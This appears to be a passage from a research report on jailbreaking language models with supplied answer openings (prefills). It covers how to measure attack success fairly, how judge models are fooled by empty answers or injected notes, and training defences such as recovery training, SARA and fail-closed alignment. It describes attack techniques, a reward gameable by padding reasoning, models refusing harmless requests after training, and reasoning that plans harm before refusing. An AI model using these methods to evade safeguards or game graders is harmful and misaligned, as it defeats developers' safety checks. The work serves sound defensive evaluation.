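| VerifyBench-Hard accuracy | 84.4% | 82.5% |

The repair caused no clear loss of accuracy. A more serious gap is that the researchers tested the repaired judges only on fixed sets of answers and never trained a policy against them, as Gupta and Joshi point out. A policy in training keeps producing new kinds of answer, some of which may fool a judge that rejects all ten test strings.

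A related repair by Gupta and Joshi partly passed that test. They report that fine-tuning a judge on strings that had fooled it prevented all eight of the collapses seen with the original judge. New strings still fooled the repaired judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

### Other weaknesses, and judges in 2026

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 works on judge models, chosen from 863 screened. It divides attacks on judges into those that corrupt the judge before use and those that manipulate it through what it reads. The first group includes poisoned training data and altered grading rubrics. In one study, poisoning 1% of a judge's training data tripled the attacker's score. In another, small wording changes to a rubric cut a judge's accuracy on harmlessness by up to 27.9%, though the judge still did well on the benchmark used to check it.

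The second group includes instructions hidden in the graded text and superficial changes to it. The survey counts the empty answers as superficial changes, along with emoji inserted into harmful text, which made safety judges flag the text less often. It also says judges approve empty answers because they solve the question themselves, but the original study offered this only as a hypothesis.

The strongest recent judges are good at resisting instructions in the graded text. Subramanian (2026), in *To Jev or Not to Jev*, had judges choose between a right and a wrong answer, then added a note to the wrong one telling the evaluator that this answer was verified and should win. The note reversed 0.4% to 2.3% of the correct verdicts from Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5, but 77.3% of those from the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B. All the judges were told to ignore claims about grading.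 Haiku's accuracy rose when the note was present, perhaps because it treated the note as a reason for suspicion.

The same judges were much easier to sway with changes that gave no instructions. Fake citations changed about 30% of their verdicts, and rewriting the better answer in an angry, fearful or sad tone changed most of them.

Subramanian did not test empty answers, but two other 2026 studies did. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B approved the thought-process heading on 1.5% of maths problems and almost never approved any of the other 13 strings they tried. Qwen3.6-35B approved the heading on 3.2% but one single-character answer on 84.7%. A judge that rarely approves the best-known empty answer can therefore still approve a different one most of the time.

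*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (May 2026) reports that a reward model wrongly accepted 11.5% of responses that had no final answer. Without the fixed rules that checked part of the model's work, the rate was 15.1%.

Judges that grade safety have a similar weakness, which matters to anyone who uses them to measure an attack's success. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026), adding a refusal sentence before harmful text reversed 39% to 88% of the correct verdicts from three small language models, but only 0.4% of those from a dedicated classifier.

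## How to test a model's resistance to supplied openings

A test of resistance to supplied openings compares how often a model produces forbidden content with a supplied opening and without one. The result also depends on the requests, the number of attempts and the judge, so two testers can get very different figures for the same model. The most thorough example is the February 2026 study of prefills by Struppek and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute. It covers 50 open-weight models from six providers, and its detailed results show how much each of these choices affects the figures.

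A sound test has eight steps:

1. Choose requests that the model clearly should not answer.
2. State what the attacker controls, including where the opening goes.
3. Write several kinds of opening and several variants of each.
4. Send every request without an opening as many times as with one, under the same settings.
5. Set the threshold for success before looking at any replies.
6. Have two judges grade only the text that the model wrote, without seeing the opening.
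7. Grade the reasoning stage and the final answer separately.
8. Try the same kinds of opening on harmless problems with known answers, to check that the model remains competent.

### Requests and access

Some benchmarks contain "harmful" requests that a safe model could reasonably answer, so a high success rate on them partly measures ordinary helpfulness. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined 160 requests that an earlier study had used to compare jailbreaks. Depending on the model, 31% to 52% of them succeeded without any attack. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy.

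Struppek and colleagues avoided this problem by using ClearHarm, a set of 179 unambiguously harmful requests that focuses on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also used StrongREJECT, whose requests cover subjects such as illegal goods, hate and disinformation. When they sent DeepSeek-R1 each request 115 times without supplying an opening, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 83.2% of the ClearHarm requests but only 21.7% of the StrongREJECT ones. Most ClearHarm requests are general questions that need little reasoning, so the results may not hold for specialised technical ones.

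An operator that wants to test one of its own rules has to write its own test requests. The library from the earlier examples could invent several mystery novels, put their plots in the catalogue and ask the assistant how each one ends. The assistant can't have learned these endings in training, and the judge can compare each reply with the true ending.

The position of the opening matters as much as the request. Struppek and colleagues found that openings in the reasoning stage of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B obtained harmful content on 25% of requests, compared with 100% for openings in its final answer with the reasoning stage skipped. Brůna and colleagues found that forged reasoning could fail on its own but be highly effective when followed by an opening, so a tester should try each position separately and then together. If users of a hosted product cannot write in the model's turn, a tester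 should test requested openings and fabricated turns. Prefill results are weak evidence of how well those attacks will work.

### Matching the number of attempts

Repeating a plain request raises the chance that it succeeds at least once, just as repeating an attack does. If a model gives forbidden content in 2% of its replies to plain requests, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is 9.6% with 5 attempts and, as in the earlier example, about 90% with 115. If a tester tried 115 openings that had no effect and compared the result with a single plain request, the openings would seem to raise the success rate from 2% to about 90%.

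Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison with this flaw, in which a new attack scored 89% and an older one 31%. The first figure came from the best of 392 replies to each request, and the second from a single reply. They also sent Llama 2 7B each of the 160 requests described above 50 times, at a high temperature and without any attack. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply succeeded. The best of 17 jailbreaks in the earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, with a similar but not identical judge.

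The calculation of 90% for 115 attempts assumes that every request is equally difficult, which is rarely true. If request i succeeds with probability pᵢ on each attempt, the expected success rate over n requests is

(1/n) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

Suppose the model always answers 2 requests in 100 and never answers the other 98. The success rate is 2% after one attempt and still 2% after 115. A single-attempt rate of 2% can therefore mean anything from 2% to about 90% after 115 attempts, so the tester has to run the baseline to find the actual rate.

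To match their 115 openings, Struppek and colleagues also sent each request 115 times with no opening. They divided these plain attempts into 23 groups of five, one for each kind of opening. In its most successful group of five attempts, Kimi-K2-Thinking gave harmful answers to 7.8% of requests. If attempts were independent and requests equally difficult, that rate would rise to about 85% after 115 attempts, but the actual figure was 8.9%. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose much further, from 53.6% to 83.2%.

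A model that refuses every request on one attempt may still answer some of them when they are repeated. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without any attack. None succeeded on a single attempt. After 100 attempts at the software's default temperature, half of the requests had produced at least one reply that a strict judge model rated harmful. The figure was about 42% in an informal check by hand.

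The baseline also has to use the same reasoning and temperature settings as the attack. Without any supplied opening, GPT-OSS-120B gave a harmful answer to 0.6% of plain requests over 115 attempts when its reasoning stage was active, and to 29.6% when the stage was skipped. A tester who skipped the reasoning only when using openings would attribute the whole difference to the openings. Temperature also affects the results. On two Llama 2 models, Chouldechova and colleagues found that the single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% at all but the highest temperatures, while the chance of at least one success in 49 attempts rose with temperature.

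Once the conditions match, the tester can subtract the baseline. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026), which reuses the 23 kinds of opening from the FAR.AI study, defines the effect of an opening as

P(comply | request, opening) − P(comply | request)

The difference between the success rates with and without an opening measures how much the opening adds, but it can mislead on its own. Over 115 attempts, openings raised the success rate by 16 points on DeepSeek-R1 and by 91 points on Kimi-K2-Thinking. DeepSeek-R1 looks far more resistant by this measure, but only because it already answered most of the plain requests. A report should give both rates as well as the difference.

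The number of attempts allowed can reverse a ranking of attacks. Nguyen and colleagues compared a fictional-scenario attack with one that keeps rewriting the request. On Vicuna, the fictional-scenario attack had a success rate of 32% with one attempt, and the rewriting attack had 64% with up to 25. When each was allowed up to five attempts, the fictional-scenario attack reached 66% and the rewriting attack 16%. The lower limit also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal. They recommend plotting success rate against the number of attempts, which lets readers compare two attacks at any number they consider realistic.

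### What counts as a success

The crudest check looks for refusal phrases and counts any reply without one as a success. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, and this check gave it a success rate of 96.0% across three models. The rate was 2.7% with a judge model that also accounted for how specific and convincing the replies were. Many replies neither refused nor helped. Of 50 Vicuna replies the researchers read, 31 only translated the request back into English.

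Struppek and colleagues set a stricter standard. In their main results, a reply counts as a success only if it passes two judges. The first, GPT-OSS-Safeguard, scores each reply from 0 to 5 for how much it would help someone carry out the harmful request. To pass, a reply must score at least 4, which means it gives detailed guidance that is likely to work. A reply in which the model agrees to help but offers nothing useful scores 1. The second judge, Qwen3Guard, only labels replies as harmful or not.

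Neither judge sees the opening. The first judge is told to treat an explicit agreement to help as a violation, so if it saw the opening, it might penalise the model for words the attacker wrote. The experiments with empty answers and refusal sentences also showed that the start of an answer can sway a judge.

Requiring two judges to agree also limits false positives, which become more likely as the number of attempts per request grows. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and each request gets 115 harmless replies, it will flag at least one on about 69% of requests. Two such judges with independent errors would both flag the same harmless reply on only about 1% of requests. Real judges' errors tend to overlap, so the benefit will be smaller.

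The two judges in the FAR.AI study disagreed sharply about some models. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, the most successful kind of opening worked on 88% of requests according to GPT-OSS-Safeguard and 97% according to Qwen3Guard, but on only 32% when both had to count the same reply as a success. The most successful kind could differ between the judges, and so could which of its five variants succeeded on a given request. Part of this model's apparent resistance therefore comes from the strictness of the test.

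The same caution applies to the 25% for GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning stage. The figure was 40% with GPT-OSS-Safeguard alone and 84% with Qwen3Guard alone. Qwen3Guard also flagged at least one reply on 47% of the plain requests, compared with 8% for GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which suggests that it flagged this model's output too often. Settling such a disagreement requires people to read a sample of the disputed replies. Struppek and colleagues inspected some replies by hand and found a few errors in each direction, which they thought did not affect the overall trends.

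A judge can distort a comparison even if it is equally accurate on both models. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected result as

measured rate = T × α + F × (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, T is the share of real successes that the judge catches and F is the share of failures that it wrongly counts. Suppose two models both have a true rate of 50%. If T is 90% and F is 30% on the first, the measured rate is 60%. If T is 76% and F is 16% on the second, it is 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both, but the first model looks considerably less safe. Testers should therefore check the judge against human labels separately for each model and each type of attack.

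For reasoning models, the tester must also decide whether harmful content in the reasoning counts as a successful attack. When Struppek and colleagues supplied the start of the reasoning, most models wrote the harmful content there, often as organised instructions, and then refused in the final answer. They counted these cases as successes, which is right for an open-weight model because the attacker can read everything it writes. But if a hosted service hides the reasoning, the user may receive only the refusal. Reporting separate success rates for the reasoning and the final answer would cover both situations.

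### Results of the FAR.AI study

Struppek and colleagues report two success rates. Both count a kind of opening as successful on a request if any of its five variants works. The best-strategy rate is the share of requests on which the single most successful kind works. The any-strategy rate is the share on which at least one of the 23 kinds works. For example, if one kind of opening gets a model to reveal the endings of two novels out of four, and another gets it to reveal the ending of a third, the best-strategy rate is 50% and the any-strategy rate is 75%.

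The table gives both rates on ClearHarm, with matching baselines. Both judges had to agree on every success.

| Model | Plain request, best group of 5 | Plain request, any of 115 | Best strategy | Any strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 53.6% | 83.2% | 96.1% | 99.4% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 7.8% | 8.9% | 91.6% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, reasoning skipped | 14.5% | 29.6% | 90.5% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 7.3% | 87.2% | 97.2% |
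| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 16.2% | 73.7% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 0.6% | 32.4% | 75.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, opening in reasoning | 0.6% | 0.6% | 17.3% | 25.1% |

For five of the six models, the best strategy worked on 74% to 96% of requests, and at least one opening worked on nearly every request. The matched baselines rule out repetition as the main explanation, except on DeepSeek-R1, where plain requests alone produced most of the successes. Qwen3-Next Thinking was the most resistant, but trying every opening still worked on three-quarters of the 179 requests, with a margin of error of about six percentage points either way.

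The best-strategy rate describes an attacker who knows which strategy works best on the model and makes five attempts, while the any-strategy rate describes one who tries every strategy. On Qwen3-Next Thinking, the two rates are 43 points apart. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that, for two other families of attack on three models, the success rate for all tested versions together was 18 to 33 points higher than for the best single version. A report that gives only the best-strategy rate can therefore miss many of the requests at risk.

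The content of the opening made a large difference. A generic agreement to help succeeded on an average of 19.6% of requests across the six models, and an agreement that named the requested content succeeded on 47.1%. In the library example, the first would be "Of course, I can help with that" and the second "Of course, I can tell you how the lighthouse mystery ends". Openings that imitated an internal system message were the most successful, averaging 73.7%. Openings that scrambled the text, for example by reversing words or inserting punctuation, did badly. Openings tailored to a particular model did better than general ones on the models that had resisted most.

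Larger models were not consistently safer. Most families had similar any-strategy rates at every size, but among the Qwen3-2507 Thinking models the rate rose from 70% at 4 billion parameters to 78% at 30 billion and 84% at 235 billion. A small model's result therefore doesn't show whether a larger one in the same family will resist. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures describe open-weight models that newer ones have since overtaken.

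### Choosing the openings

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis (2026) show in *Sockpuppetting* why it is risky to save time by testing only the opening that worked best elsewhere. In a smaller study, first published in January, they tried three versions of one opening on Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, using 100 harmful requests from AdvBench. The versions differed mainly in formatting.

The ranking of the openings changed from model to model. On Qwen3-8B, one opening succeeded on 98% of requests and the standard one on 61%. On Llama-3.1-8B, those two were about equally effective, and the standard opening did better than it had on Qwen3-8B. When a request counted as a success if any of the three openings worked, the success rate was 22% on Gemma-7B, 90% on Llama-3.1-8B and 99% on Qwen3-8B. This was 13 points higher than the best single opening on Llama-3.1-8B, but almost the same as the best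 single opening on the other two models.

Of the three models, Qwen3-8B also complied least often with plain requests and most often when an opening was supplied. Testing with plain requests alone would have ranked it the safest.

The study is less carefully designed than FAR.AI's. The researchers used a single judge model, which they checked only informally, after replacing an earlier one that labeled too many replies as refusals. They tried each plain request once but made up to three attempts with openings. This mismatch matters little, because all three models refused more than 93% of plain requests and most of the gains were far larger than two extra attempts could explain. They also set each model to always choose its most probable token, so repeating a plain request would have produced the same reply. A matched baseline would need some randomness in token selection.

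Dotsinski and Eustratiadis advise developers to test defences against a range of openings, because a defence tested only against the standard one may look stronger than it is. Computing time shouldn't prevent this, as their whole prefill experiment took about 7 hours on an A100 GPU, compared with about 64 hours for a method that optimises a separate attack for each request.

If a model's training included supplied openings, the test needs different ones. Otherwise a good score may only show that the model has learned to recognise the openings it trained on. *INSEP* (2026), which proposes a defence for open-weight models, trains on a pool of 86 openings and tests on different ones. The test also needs openings of different lengths, because a model that recovers from a short fixed opening may not recover from what *J-Anchor* (2026) calls a "deep prefill", which runs to several sentences or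 contains part of an answer.

A model might also notice the planted text and behave differently because of it. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) measured whether models could tell their own earlier text from text inserted by someone else. When the question did not mention that insertion was possible, almost every model did little better than chance. A question that explained prefill attacks in detail raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 on software-engineering transcripts from 54.3% to 86.3%. Test prompts should therefore avoid mentioning prefills. These figures measure only what models report, though, and a model might react to unfamiliar text without identifying it as planted.

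### Checking that answers remain competent

An opening can get past a refusal and still leave the attacker with a poor answer. Checking the accuracy of harmful answers would require specialists in dangerous subjects, so Struppek and colleagues measured accuracy on harmless problems instead. They wrote similar openings for problems in MATH-500, a set of maths questions, and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and compared the model's accuracy with and without the openings.

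When its reasoning stage was skipped, GPT-OSS-120B scored 10 to 54 percentage points below its 96.2% baseline on MATH-500 with almost every kind of opening. The most successful kind lowered its score by 17 points. The drop on GPQA Diamond was smaller, averaging about 15 points. The two Qwen3-Next models, which kept their reasoning, lost little or nothing on MATH-500 with most openings.

The losses probably come mainly from skipping the reasoning stage, so they matter most for requests that need several steps of reasoning. An attacker who wants a fact the model has memorised may lose very little. The check also assumes that a model that stays accurate on maths will stay accurate on harmful subjects, which is plausible but untested.

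A second comparison used versions of three models whose parameters had been edited to stop them from refusing. GPT-5.2 compared the best answer from each edited model with the best answer that an opening had obtained from the original, reading each pair in both orders. It preferred the answers obtained with openings 87% of the time for GPT-OSS-120B, but it preferred the edited models' answers 86% of the time for Qwen3-Next Instruct and 92% of the time for Qwen3-Next Thinking. Attacks with similar success rates can therefore differ greatly in how much the attacker gains.

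### Single messages and conversations

A prefill test usually sends one request and grades one reply, but an attacker can also use requested openings and fabricated turns in a longer conversation. In the Cisco report *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models with 30,090 single prompts and 6,986 multi-turn attacks, in which the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models need more testing and protection.

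The two tests ranked the models differently:

| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

Amazon's Nova 2 Lite looks much weaker than Gemini 3 Pro in the single-turn test, but it had the lowest multi-turn rate of all 15 models. Single-turn and multi-turn rates differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the models. Settings also affected the results, with Grok 4.1 Fast's multi-turn rate at 88.30% with reasoning off and 43.47% with it on.

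Conversation length may not be the only cause. An attacker in a conversation can do everything that a single message allows and then continue, so longer conversations should not make the attacker less successful on the same requests. The large drops for Nova 2 Lite and two other Nova models therefore suggest that the two sets of prompts differed in other ways. Cisco chose its prompts partly for their high success rates, and it tested the models without the filters that a finished product might have.

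Small differences between models mean little. Each model faced about 466 multi-turn attacks, so rates near 12% have a margin of error of roughly three points. Six of the models are within 2.4 points of one another, and their order could easily change if the test were repeated.

Cisco's report shows that a single-turn result is a poor substitute for a multi-turn one, but Cisco did not test supplied openings separately. A tester could do so with an automated attacker such as GOAT, which can use response priming in a conversation. The tester would compare its results with those from conversations of the same length in which GOAT may use every tactic except priming. Without that comparison, the success rate would combine the effect of the opening with the effect of the extra turns.

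## How training changes a model's resistance

A model that has learned to refuse only in its first few words can learn to refuse later if its training includes cases where the refusal has to come late. The table compares several methods researchers have tried, by their training inputs and what the training rewards.

| Method | What the model sees | What the training rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery training | A harmful request and the start of a harmful answer | A refusal from that point on |
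| RECAP | A request and the start of flawed reasoning | A safe final answer |
| SARA | The same as RECAP | A safe final answer, plus reasoning that recognises the harm early |
| Consistency training | A harmful request with and without an opening | The same predictions in both cases |
| Fail-closed alignment | A harmful request, with known refusal signals removed from the model's activations | A refusal |
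| Answer-then-check | A request, a summary of the intended answer and a safety check | Imitating that sequence or, in a later version, a safe summary and answer |
| ShallowDefend | A conversation that ends in a harmful or harmless request | The right decision to comply or refuse or, in another version, a safe reply |

### Recovery training

Qi and colleagues proposed recovery training in 2024 as a remedy for shallow alignment, and tried it on Llama 2 and Gemma. Each example contains a harmful request, the first words of a harmful answer, and then a refusal. For the library's assistant, the answer might begin "In the last chapter, the keeper" and continue "I'm sorry, but I can't reveal how the novel ends." Ordinary refusal training raises P(refusal | x). Recovery training raises

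P(refusal | x, harmful opening)

which is the probability that matters once an attacker has supplied the opening. In the toy model of turning back, this means a higher h at later sentences. Prefills worked much less often after the training.

Coalson and Hong (2026) later found, in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, that recovery training can have serious side effects. They used it as a baseline for their own method and tested five models with six attacks that rewrite the user's message. They also counted how many of 50 harmless but alarming-sounding requests each model answered, and had a judge model rate each model's conversation out of 10. Each cell gives the result before and after recovery training.

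| Model | Average attack success rate | Harmless requests answered | Conversation rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 14.2% → 2.2% | 72% → 30% | 6.0 → 5.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 10.9% → 2.2% | 98% → 26% | 6.4 → 3.8 |
| Gemma2-2B | 40.9% → 2.6% | 98% → 40% | 6.8 → 4.0 |
| Gemma2-9B | 47.5% → 39.6% | 100% → 100% | 6.8 → 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 28.5% → 9.0% | 94% → 98% | 7.0 → 4.8 |

None of the six attacks is a prefill, so the table shows the training's other effects rather than how well it defends against prefills. On three models, the training made the attacks succeed much less often but also made the model refuse most of the harmless requests. Llama3-8B answered 49 of the 50 harmless requests before the training and 13 after it.

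The training did little to stop attacks on Gemma2-9B. One attack, which scrambles word order, succeeded 82% of the time both before and after training. Coalson and Hong found that this attack reduced the model's internal refusal signal by 96.4%. When they restored the signal during generation, the success rate fell to zero, whereas adding a random signal of the same size left the rate at 80%. The trained model evidently still depended on one signal that an attacker could suppress. The training settings may also have suited this model badly, because Coalson and Hong used the originally recommended settings when they had to train a model themselves.

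### Starting from flawed reasoning

RECAP applies recovery training to the reasoning stage. For some requests, it starts the model's reasoning with a deliberately misleading passage, such as one that favours complying with a harmful request. The model writes the rest of the reasoning and the answer, and reinforcement learning rewards a safe answer. The model therefore learns from its own continuations. Supervised fine-tuning would instead train it to imitate a fixed line of reasoning, and a small departure from that line in real use could lead to situations the training never covered.

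Because RECAP's reward depends only on the answer, a model can earn all of it by reasoning towards harmful content and then refusing. Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, set out to fix this. Their method, SARA (Safety-Aware Reasoning Alignment), appeared in September and also scores the reasoning. A judge model looks for the earliest sentence that recognises the harmful intent and uses it as a reason to refuse, stop or change direction. On a harmful request, the reward is

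½ × R × (1 − k/N) + ½ × A

where R and A are safety scores between 0 and 1 for the reasoning and the answer, N is the number of sentences in the reasoning, and k is the number that come before the first qualifying sentence. If no sentence qualifies, k equals N and the first half of the reward is zero.

Suppose two attempts each contain 20 sentences of reasoning followed by an answer, and both the reasoning and the answer score 1 for safety. In one attempt, the model recognises the harm in the sixth sentence, so k is 5 and the reward is 0.875. In the other, it never recognises the harm, and the reward is 0.5. A reward for the answer alone would give both attempts 1. The training compares attempts at the same request, so the model would not learn from equal rewards which line of reasoning was better.

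A model could exploit the formula by padding its reasoning. If it recognises the harm at the sixth sentence and then extends its reasoning to 100 sentences, the reward rises from 0.875 to 0.975.

Zhou and colleagues compared the two methods on two DeepSeek-R1 models built on Qwen. They trained both on the same 2,000 requests, half harmful and half harmless, and added flawed reasoning to half of them. The table shows the results on 313 harmful requests when an attacker supplies the start of the reasoning.

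| Model | Training | Reasoning turns away from the harm | Final answer is safe | Reasoning and answer agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None | 53.4% | 87.9% | 66.8% |
| 8B | RECAP | 57.8% | 99.4% | 70.9% |
| 8B | SARA | 75.1% | 97.4% | 85.3% |
| 14B | None | 32.9% | 53.7% | 74.4% |
| 14B | RECAP | 70.9% | 99.0% | 80.5% |
| 14B | SARA | 77.0% | 95.9% | 84.7% |

The reasoning and the answer agree when both are safe or both are unsafe. On the 8B model, at least 28% of responses combined unsafe reasoning with a safe answer with RECAP, compared with at most 15% with SARA. The improvement was much smaller on the 14B model, where RECAP had already made most of the reasoning safe. However, the models gave more unsafe answers with SARA than with RECAP, 8 compared with 2 on the 8B model and 13 compared with 3 on the 14B model.

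Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on who can read the reasoning. SARA's safer reasoning matters more on an open-weight model, and RECAP's safer answers matter more on a service that hides the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues call any mismatch "deceptive safety alignment", but their measure doesn't detect an intention to deceive. It also counts a model that doesn't recover from planted reasoning until it starts its answer.

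A simpler reward did nearly as well on the 8B model. When Zhou and colleagues rewarded only the overall safety of the reasoning, 99.4% of the final answers were safe and 84.4% of responses agreed. The full formula's main advantage was that the reasoning explicitly turned away from the harm more often (75.1% against 64.2%). The same judge model supplied part of SARA's reward and measured this result, so some of the gain may be specific to that judge.

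Neither method made these models much less useful. On a set of harmless requests that models often refuse, the 8B model's helpfulness score was 67.6% before training, 67.0% with RECAP and 91.2% with SARA. The 14B model started at 97.8% and stayed within two points of that. Accuracy on school maths changed by less than one point in every case.

### Training a model to disregard the opening

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a request the same way with and without an attack. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, from June 2026, applies it to prefills. The researchers wrote 23 openings for each harmful request in ClearHarm and trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-27B on them.

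The most successful version works on the model's output. The software gives the original model a request with no opening and records its probabilities for the first token of the answer. The model in training then gets the same request with an opening, and at every position in that opening, training pushes its next-token probabilities towards the recorded ones. After "In the last chapter, the keeper", the library's assistant would learn to be as likely to start a refusal as if the reply were still blank. This is similar to recovery training, but the target is the original model's own first-token probabilities instead of a refusal that someone else wrote.

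The researchers measured attack-induced compliance, which is how much an opening raises the compliance rate. After training, it fell from 52% to 0% on Llama and from 36% to 0% on Gemma, tested on 50 new pairs of requests and openings. With only 50 pairs, a true increase in compliance of a few percentage points could easily go unnoticed. The training also included some ordinary refusal examples, which may account for part of the improvement.

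A score of zero does not show that a model is safe or useful, because a model that complied with everything or refused everything would also score zero. Llama's general-knowledge score barely changed with training, from 59.4% to 58.6%, but that test does not measure needless refusals. Developers who use openings for legitimate purposes, such as forcing a data format, should check that they still work after this kind of training.

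Three other versions tried to match the model's internal activations or attention with and without the opening. They failed because a language model reads from left to right, so an opening that comes after the request cannot affect what the model computes while reading the request. The internal states that these methods compare are therefore already identical, which leaves nothing to train on. One version left Llama almost unchanged and raised attack-induced compliance on Gemma from 36% to 80%. A version that matched activations reached 0%, but only when combined with the output-based training.

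Training against other problems gave Gemma some protection from prefills. On a separate set of openings, attack-induced compliance fell from 52% to 34% after consistency training on ordinary jailbreaks, and from 52% to 40% after training the model to stay calm when a user repeatedly rejects its answers. The paper's main text reports that the calmness training also raised successful jailbreaks from 49% to 87%, but its appendix gives the same figures as a rise in refusals.

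Bach and colleagues also train on predictions, but they try to move the model further from its base version. Their approach is to have the model imitate a teacher whose score for each token is

1.2 × aligned model's score − 0.2 × base model's score

This exaggerates every difference between the base model and the aligned model by a fifth. A further penalty lowers the scores of the tokens that the base model favors most strongly relative to the aligned model. Successful attacks reportedly fell by 48% to 98% across Llama and Qwen models, with general abilities intact. These are relative reductions, so after a 48% reduction, an attack that had worked 90% of the time would still work about 47% of the time.

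### Giving the model several ways to refuse

Fail-closed alignment, which Coalson and Hong proposed in February 2026, addresses models' reliance on a single refusal direction, like the one that Zhao and colleagues removed from Qwen3-14B. Removing such a direction from four other chat models raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from about 2% to between 60% and 92%. In the notation used earlier, removal replaces the activation h with

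h − ⟨h, v⟩v

Coalson and Hong train the model to refuse without that direction, and repeat the process ten times:

1. Find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Remove it from the activations, along with all the directions found earlier.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests under these conditions, while keeping its predictions on harmless requests close to those of the original model.

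The method created backups. When Coalson and Hong removed all ten directions from the trained Llama3-8B at once, the attack success rate (ASR) rose only from 0% to 1%. In a variant where each round removed only the latest direction, the ASR rose to 97%.

The prefill tests began the model's answer with the first 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 tokens of an agreement to each harmful request. The average success rate over five models and all five lengths fell from 49.6% before training to 21.7% after it. The rate after training varied widely between models. It was at most 5.5% on Gemma2-2B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2.5-14B, but between 83.5% and 87.5% on Llama3-8B. Llama3-8B accounts for about 17 of the 21.7 points, and the other four models average about 6%.

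Llama3-8B was the most resistant of the five models to attacks in the user's message, which succeeded 0.5% of the time on average. A developer who tested only those attacks would have picked the model that did worst against prefills. This may be because the training examples contain refusals only at the start of an answer, so the model may be able to refuse only from there. But the Gemma and Qwen models had the same kind of training and resisted prefills, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Coalson and Hong conclude that some models may still need training on prefills.

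The rate of needless refusals also varied. Three of the trained models answered between 88% and 96% of the alarming but harmless requests, while Gemma2-9B answered 76% and Llama2-7B only 46%. These figures may overstate how often the models would answer less familiar requests of this kind, because the training data included 200 other requests from the same benchmark.

### Checking before answering

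Other methods teach the model to write out a safety judgment before it replies. In answer-then-check training, the model summarises the answer it would give, checks the summary against a safety policy, and then writes the reply the user sees. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoned Safety Alignment* that a disguised request can look harmless even when its answer is plainly harmful. If a visitor asked the library's assistant where the keeper is on the last page, the assistant's summary would contain the ending, and the check could catch it.

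The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on about 80,000 examples of this sequence. To see whether the order mattered, they also used the same requests to train models to check the request before answering. Against two attacks, checking the planned answer worked 93.3% of the time and checking the request worked 90.0% of the time, so most of the benefit seems to come from having a written check at all.

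Their prefill test used one fixed text, which imitates the start of the safety check but leaves the summary empty. The table shows how many of the trained Llama model's replies to 313 harmful requests were unsafe.

| Form of the request | Without the supplied text | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 2 | 4 |
| Rewritten to persuade | 10 | 13 |
| Set inside nested fiction | 2 | 7 |
| Rewritten until it worked on another model | 32 | 68 |

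On average, the share of safe replies fell from 96.3% to 92.7%, so the share of unsafe replies roughly doubled, from 3.7% to 7.3%. Cao and colleagues describe this as a small loss. They also say that the model remained safer than rival defences, but they had tested those defences without the supplied text.

The test doesn't show how the model would respond to stronger attacks. The fixed text neither agrees to help nor begins a harmful answer, but an attacker who controls the model's turn could write past the safety check and start the final answer directly. It's also unclear whether the text went into the model's turn, because Cao and colleagues suggest blocking it by rejecting user messages that contain the safety check's markers.

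This training made the models less likely to refuse harmless requests. On one benchmark, the Llama model answered 97.2% of them, up from 93.6%. Average scores on maths, coding and general knowledge fell by about two points on both models, and Qwen took about a third longer to answer a set of maths problems. A variant that skips the check on ordinary requests removed nearly all of that delay.

The summaries can also contain the harmful material that the final answer withholds. On plain harmful requests, they averaged only 0.62 on a safety scale from 0 to 1. A version trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded safe summaries scored 0.99.

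*ShallowDefend* has the model write a short assessment of the user's intent and a decision before each reply. In the simpler version, the model decides either to comply or to refuse. The researchers know in advance whether each training conversation is harmful, so a rule can check the decision on the final turn without a judge model. They reason that if alignment is shallow, the start of a response is the best place for a safety decision.

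Training with this rule raised the average share of safe replies on five multi-turn tests from 59.9% to 90.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 46.1% to 93.4% for Qwen3-8B. The researchers describe the loss of helpfulness as modest, but on one benchmark of harmless requests, refusals rose from 30.0% to 54.4% for Llama and from 15.6% to 56.8% for Qwen.

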